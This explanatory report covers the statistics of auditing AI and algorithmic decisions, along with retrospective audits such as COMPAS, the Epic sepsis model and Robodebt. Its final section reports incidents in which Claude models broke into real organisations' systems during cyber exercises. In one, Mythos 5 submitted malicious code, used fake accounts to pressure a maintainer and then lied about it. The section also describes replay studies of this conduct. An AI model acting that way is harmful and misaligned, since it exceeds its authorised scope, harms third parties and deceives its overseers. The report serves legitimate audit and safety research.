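A researcher can avoid the effect of surprises by comparing forecasts with each other instead of with outcomes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) did this with questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and found that the strongest standard models made very similar predictions. This similarity is not necessarily a fault, since two excellent forecasters should usually agree, but it limits what averaging can add. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. If two models forecast 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, their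 squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from the average forecast of 0.7, so the average forecast's squared error is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. If both models had forecast 0.7, each would have had a squared error of 0.09, and averaging would not have reduced it.

The direction of the errors can also help show whether they come from bias or an unexpected event. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that different models making live trading recommendations shared a tendency to be too optimistic. It grouped the results by market conditions known in advance, which makes it easier to distinguish a persistent bias from the effect of one unexpected fall in the market.

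## How many cases must still be checked against reality?

Reviewers can use contradictions, failed invariance tests and disagreements to decide which cases to check first, but they still need a random sample of cases with known answers to measure how common errors are.

Suppose a model decides 10,000 insurance claims, and a second model agrees with 9,200 of the decisions. Assessors can establish the right answer to any claim by requesting documents and interviewing the people involved, but each claim takes them a day. They review all 800 disputed claims and find that the first model was wrong on 350. They still don't know how many of the 9,200 agreed decisions are wrong, and it could be none or thousands. Adding more models may not help much, since the 32 models that Li and colleagues tested carried about as much information as two independent votes.

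### The rule of three

The assessors next draw 300 claims at random from the 9,200 and find no errors. Some of the remaining claims may still be wrong. If a share p of the agreed decisions is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

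p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. For 300 claims the bound is 1%, which allows about 92 hidden errors among the 9,200. With the 350 known errors, the first model may have made as many as 442. If the assessors had found one error in their 300 claims, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the bound would rise to about 145 hidden errors.

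The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the agreed decisions may contain no errors. But the sample does rule out an error rate as high as the one in the study by Kohli, where all nine judges were wrong about 9% of the time when they agreed. At that rate, the assessors would have found about 27 errors.

Finding no errors in a sample also means little if the review would have missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long a trial looked for side effects before accepting that it found none. An assessor who sees the model's decision first and approves it without much thought will also find no errors.

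### Where to spend the reviews

Suppose the assessors can review only 500 claims, and the first model is wrong on 1% of the agreed claims and 50% of the disputed ones. To correct as many errors as possible, they should review only disputed claims, where they will find about 250 errors, compared with about five if they reviewed only agreed claims.

If the assessors want to measure the overall error rate, most of the reviews should go to the agreed claims. Dividing the reviews in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is a group's size and p its error rate, gives the most precise estimate. This works out to 9,200 × 0.0995 ≈ 915 for the agreed claims and 800 × 0.5 = 400 for the disputed ones, so the agreed claims get about 350 of the 500 reviews. The assessors then weight each group's error rate by its size: 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 50% ≈ 4.9%.

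The formula needs the error rates that the assessors are trying to measure, so they must start with a guess. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested guesses based on an automatic grader's scores. The researchers used 19 question-answering systems for which people had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers. They sorted each system's answers into ten groups by score and compared two ways of choosing 250 for human review. One sampled every group in proportion to its size, and the other took more from groups where the scores suggested uncertainty.

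The second method gave more accurate estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, and for one it halved the mean squared error. For another system, the grader was almost certain about the answers it scored highest, so the method cut the reviews in that group from 25 to 5. But only 77% of those answers had support, and the mean squared error rose by 72%. The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling, which would mean checking 460 agreed and 40 disputed claims in the insurance example.

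### Correcting a machine judge with a few known answers

A small verified sample can also correct a much larger set of machine judgements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this that makes no assumptions about the system producing the judgements, and demonstrates it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,200 questions and a judge model marks every answer. Experts then check a random 200:

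| | Experts say right | Experts say wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says right | 150 | 20 |
| Judge says wrong | 10 | 20 |

The judge marked 85% of these answers right, but only 80% were, so it was too generous by five points. It marked 88% of the other 10,000 answers right. Subtracting five points gives an estimate of 83%. In general:

estimate = judge's average on the unverified cases + average of (truth − judge's verdict) on the verified cases

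The judge's bias cancels out, however large it is. But if its verdicts are barely correlated with the truth, they add noise, and the estimate can be worse than one from the 200 verified answers alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets. The judge approved 85% of the verified answers and 88% of the rest, which suggests that the experts' sample was slightly hard. The original method therefore adds the full three points to the experts' 80%, while *PPI++* would add about 1.6 because this judge's verdicts are only loosely correlated with the truth.

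The resulting estimate, 81.6%, has a margin of error of about 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the experts' sample alone. Without the judge, the experts would have had to check about 260 answers to get the same precision. The judge agrees with the experts 85% of the time, and its 10,000 verdicts saved them about 60 reviews.

The older Rogan–Gladen correction uses how often the judge recognises right answers (94% here) and wrong ones (50%). It would turn the same three-point difference into seven points and estimate 87%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that prediction-powered inference was less biased and gave more efficient confidence intervals across a wide range of settings.

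A correction estimated for one chatbot may not be valid for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's errors may differ from one model to another, which makes comparisons between models especially fragile. An evaluator comparing two chatbots may therefore need a verified sample for each.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half

The saving in verified cases depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n verified cases are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) verified cases without it. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore cut the number of verified cases needed by at most half.

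An example shows why. A model that gets 90 of 100 answers right makes ten errors. If the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, the judge also makes ten mistakes, as many as there are errors to find. How useful it is depends on the kind of mistakes:

| The judge's ten mistakes | Answers it marks wrong | ρ² | What 200 verified cases are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten right answers | 20 | 0.44 | 360 |
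| Rejects five right answers and misses five errors | 10 | 0.20 | about 250 |
| Misses all ten errors | 0 | none | 200 |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, but the last one approves everything, so it is useless. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge will save any work.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The true scores and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference itself.
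- The verified cases are a uniform random sample.
- The method of estimation is unbiased.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

The last assumption can fail when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each verified case can count as up to four. In tests on the MMLU exam with yes-or-no verdicts, this factor exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, and it was often well below two. When the judge gave probabilities, the factor also slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge.

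### Choosing which cases to verify

Evaluators can reduce the number of cases further by not sampling them uniformly. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes a method that uses records of how 2,200 earlier models answered each question in an exam to predict which questions a new model will get right. The method selects more of the questions whose results are hard to predict, then corrects for the uneven selection. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as about 7,500 random ones. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, even for newer models.

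This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers methods that use no information about individual questions. The gain also depends on past records. When the researchers tried the method on an exam without using past results from that exam, the chosen questions were worth at most 1.32 times as many random ones. A new kind of decision may have no useful records.

Cost matters too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate what share of cases to send to an expensive reviewer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a human review costs 100 times as much as a judge's verdict. If the judge errs on 5% of cases, people should review about 7% of them. If it errs on 15%, they should review 39%, and from about 16% the judge isn't worth using. (These figures give the judge's verdicts full weight, unlike *PPI++*.)

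Reviewers should check more of the cases that are hard for the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends this and shows how to calculate the number of human ratings a study needs. But every case, including the easy ones, must have some chance of being selected. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the sampling rate could fall towards zero only if the judge were perfect.

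### Rare and severe errors

By the rule of three, showing that a model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000 takes 30,000 random cases with no such mistake. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, more than 27 years. Strictly, those miles would count only for the version of the software used to drive them. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety*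 that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

A sample with no bad outcomes may also be impossible to get because the outcome has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 liver problems were expected in a group of that size anyway, so the study added comparison groups of patients who had not received the drug.

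A tester can sometimes make a language model's rare error more common, then adjust the estimate to account for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version gives it about 50 times. Each counts as only a thousandth of an occurrence, because the original is a thousand times less likely to give that answer, so the estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of this size. But the method estimates the risk for a given prompt, so the tester still has to find the dangerous prompts.

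Reviewers can also sort cases by how much harm an error would do. If only 200 of the 10,000 insurance claims involve urgent medical treatment, the assessors can check all 200 and sample the rest.

### Answers that cost a lot

Verifying a case doesn't always require a better decider. Biologists can determine a protein's structure by experiment even if a computer can predict it better than any of them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) notes that researchers already use predicted structures to supplement experimental ones. Experiments are expensive, but a few can correct many predictions. For refused loans, a lottery like the one described earlier can supply the verified sample.

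Formal proof can also settle an answer. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a proof that it could never have found. In chess, computers have worked out the result under best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. A tester could draw random positions from this set and count a chess program's errors exactly. But the count would apply only to endgames, and the program's error rate might differ with more pieces on the board.

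The checker usually has to wait for forecasts to resolve. A random sample of forecasts is no longer random if the checker scores only those that have resolved so far. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 100 bills will become law within five years. After one year, the only forecasts that have resolved may be those for bills that have passed, because the other bills still have four years left. A model that gave every bill a 95% chance would look excellent at that point, even if most of the bills went on to fail.

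## What have retrospective audits of deployed algorithms found?

The outcomes of decisions made several years ago are often already on file. In a retrospective audit, auditors look up those outcomes, such as which patients fell ill or which defendants were arrested again.

### What an auditor needs

Suppose a hospital has used a program since 2022 to choose patients for extra care. An auditor who wants to know whether it chose well needs:

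- The inputs as they stood at the time. Staff add to medical records later, so today's file may contain facts that the program never had.
- The scores, along with the version of the program and the cut-off that the hospital was using.
- The decisions. A doctor may have overruled a score, so the score alone doesn't show who got the care.
- The outcomes, including some that the program did not try to predict.
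- The right to see these records, link them and publish the results.

Auditors can measure how accurate a program's predictions were from its scores and the outcomes alone, though its formula is useful. Getting access to the data is often the main obstacle. Researchers who work at a hospital can often study its records, journalists depend on public records laws, and a government inquiry can order officials to hand over documents. Everyone else usually has to rely on what the organisation chooses to publish.

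### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the extra help.

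The algorithm did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But the researchers also counted chronic illnesses and found that, at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 and White patients 3.8.

The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted whose care would cost the most. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute largely to unequal access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

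To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No algorithm could be expected to achieve the full increase, because the swaps relied on health records from after the patients were scored. When the researchers trained experimental algorithms on the same inputs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group if the algorithm predicted costs and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illnesses.

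The developer then found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers and tried predicting a combination of health and cost. Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

Recorded illnesses are also an imperfect measure. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and if these are more common among Black patients, the true gap was even larger.

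### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software to warn of it. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The company reported that the model distinguished patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

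Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They took the scores from 38,455 hospital stays and compared them with which patients had later met clinical criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was only 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the results were:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not |
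|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no warning | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, and they were the ones a warning could have helped most.

The company's figures may differ from later ones partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. The company had also tested the model against a less clinical definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from later tests at other hospitals ranged from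 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as the company had reported.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version produced the warnings while the old one ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the health system. The new version did better at all four:

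| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, counting every score during a stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its own tests predicted performance much better this time. But a hospital in Michigan that used Emory's cut-off would have missed many more cases, and at every site at least 74% of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The second row shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on what the auditor counts.

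The new results may still make the model look somewhat better than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so they missed cases that nobody treated. A warning could also lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers also excluded up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

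By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Two verdicts on COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, calculated the scores from the answers to 137 questions but kept the calculations secret. ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, then searched criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

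ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. Its published counts give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Flagged, as a share of those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| New arrests, as a share of those flagged | 63% | 59% |

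Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Northpointe replied that flags were about equally accurate for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants were arrested again. Both calculations were correct and used the same records.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the two measures conflict. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, m the share of those people whom the tool misses, and v the share of flagged people with a new arrest. The tool correctly flags p(1 − m) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − v)/v people wrongly. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group with no new arrest gives

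false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the defendants a tool labels high risk are arrested again, and the tool misses 40% of those who are arrested again. Its false positive rate is then 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. Unless the groups have the same rearrest rate or the tool makes no mistakes, it can have equal false positive rates only if at least one of the other two measures differs between the groups.

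More records would not have settled this dispute. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge wants a given score to indicate the same risk for everyone. The difference in false positive rates is also weak evidence of a double standard, because applying one threshold to everyone can produce it. A single threshold can mislead the outcome test in a similar way. Any bias in whom the police arrest also affects both sides' figures.

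*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in preparing the data. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. This raised the two-year rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. The false positive rate hardly changed, because it depends only on people with no new arrest. But the share of flagged people with a new arrest, Northpointe's preferred measure, came out too high. ProPublica had published the data, so anyone could check it, and many researchers had already used it by then.

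The formula was harder to check because it is secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct parts of it from public data, and its results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about how the formula works. The paper also suggests that courts may often have received miscalculated scores. A defendant who can't see the calculation is unlikely to notice a typing error that could add years to a sentence.

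The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could keep using COMPAS in sentencing if they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine the sentence.

### Robodebt

The errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme were visible years before the government stopped it. From 2015, the welfare agency compared the income people had declared while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures seemed to differ and the person didn't supply other evidence, such as old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

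Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing while receiving benefits in the other half. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so the system counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525, although the student owes nothing.

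Averaging was, in effect, a faulty consistency check, because the two records were certain to match only if the person earned the same amount all year, and many people on benefits don't. According to an analysis for the later royal commission, published by Austaxpolicy, students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

People who appealed against their debts exposed the problem. From early 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. We can't tell from successful appeals what share of all debts was wrong, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also describes how many recipients couldn't respond to the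 letters at all because of disability or distress. But the tribunal had rejected the method itself, so a few rulings were reason enough to reopen all the other cases in which the agency had used it.

The agency instead treated each ruling as a decision about one person. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where decisions were public, but it accepted its losses and kept averaging. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that this had shielded the government from bad publicity about what the decisions said and how many there were.

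The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce an end to debts based only on averaging until November 2019, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement over the government's unlawful claims of more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission's 57 recommendations included systems for bringing important tribunal rulings to the department's attention and for publishing them.

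### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* tries to make audits routine. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then compares these rates:

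impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

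The audits don't cover age or disability. *Null Compliance (2024)* prefers the term "disparate impact audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias. Like the benchmark test in lending, and unlike a correspondence audit, the ratio doesn't account for differences in applicants' qualifications. It also doesn't account for how the selected people performed, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

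Combining different jobs can hide a disparity. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. An invented example shows one way this could happen:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 |
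| Office job | 60 of 150 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool favours White applicants for both jobs, but more of the Black applicants applied for the job that is easier to get, so the combined ratio looks perfect.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective.

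The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. One company may account for several of the 17, and nobody has fully investigated whether they were violations. The department had hardly used its own investigation workbook or the city's technology experts.

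The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools during the period (Hoodline, 2026). The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law, because job applicants may not know that a tool rejected them, and those who do may not reach the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

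The review was also limited to 32 companies that researchers and civil rights advocates had identified as having published an audit, so it could not show how many employers should have published one and didn't. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit as of November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audits from 18.

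Some of the other employers may have had no duty to publish an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. The employer first decides whether its tool is covered, and an outsider can't check that without seeing how the employer makes decisions, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

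Mayuga (2025), the department's former commissioner, had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence and had received no new resources for the job. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review the audits more closely, but refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

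In 2026, the department gained a new commissioner and more money. In May, Levine (2026) told the Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* that the department could now employ 561 people, the most in its history, but had only 409. The settlements and lawsuits Levine listed concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees, and none involved Local Law 144. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

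The law's main requirements had not changed by August, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described them in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. A separate measure, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, borrow from New York's law and require employers to tell people about a tool, but they don't require a bias audit.

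New York City's agencies also use AI, and an auditor can't check their systems without first knowing which ones exist. City & State (2026) reported in August that the Comptroller had found progress in the city's oversight of these systems since 2023, but that the city still had no complete list of them.

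## What have retrospective audits of language models found?

A language model can leave a much fuller record than a hiring tool. When it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with little supervision, it produces a transcript of its instructions, written reasoning, actions and their results. An auditor can search old transcripts for conduct that nobody noticed at the time, and can restart the model from any point with one thing changed to test an explanation of what it did. Nobody could run that test on New York's bail judges, because they can't rehear an old case with the detail that may have swayed them left out.

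### How the incidents came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

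In September, Anthropic published a fuller review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It acknowledges that the first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

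Four known incidents are too few to test the wider search well, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The filter also checked only for internet access, so the search couldn't reveal much about other kinds of misconduct.

All four incidents happened during exercises that required the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The first search found six runs with break-ins, four of which were attacks by one model on the same company. Dividing six by the total of 141,006 runs doesn't give a useful rate of misconduct, because many of the 141,006 may never have reached the internet.

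The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a separate incident when its security team noticed data leaving a testing system on July 28. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This rate applies only to that exercise, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar conduct, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

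### Testing an explanation by replay

Anthropic first explained the break-ins as Claude mistaking real targets for part of a simulation. It based this explanation on Claude's written reasoning, which it later acknowledged it had relied on too heavily. A replay is a better test of the explanation. The researchers gave Claude clearer evidence that the targets were real, a change that should affect its behavior, unlike the changes in an invariance test. If Claude attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, it should have stopped.

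The most serious of the four incidents involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

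The researchers also tried inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. It soon lost much of its effect:

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

So mistaking the internet for a simulation is at best part of the explanation. The model also tended to continue with whatever it was already doing.

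The explanation was different for Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote in its reasoning that the company it had found was real, but assumed that the exercise covered it. The model used the company's systems in 69% of replays, and evidence that the company was a long-established business hardly changed this (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

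Replays can also show that good conduct was partly luck. In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each set of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

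### Did the model conceal anything?

Anthropic concluded that Claude did not try to hide evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents. The company based this on the transcripts, the models' answers to follow-up questions, replays, and tools for interpreting a model's internal activity.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5's reasoning was honest. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reasoned that the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. When researchers asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged that they might 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

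When Mythos 5 admitted that harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases, saying that everything was certainly simulated, and stopped or did less in only 7%. The model had received no new evidence between the two answers.

One of the interpretation tools translates the model's internal activity into text. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool found signs that the model was treating it as real. But the tool's text is sometimes wrong, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

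The deception in the AISI incident was plainer because it was aimed at people. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. According to Semafor, it then lied, saying this had been an innocent mistake. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

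### Telling the model that the target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's replays of this incident. A long transcript can exceed what a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from one of these summaries, just before the point where it had submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

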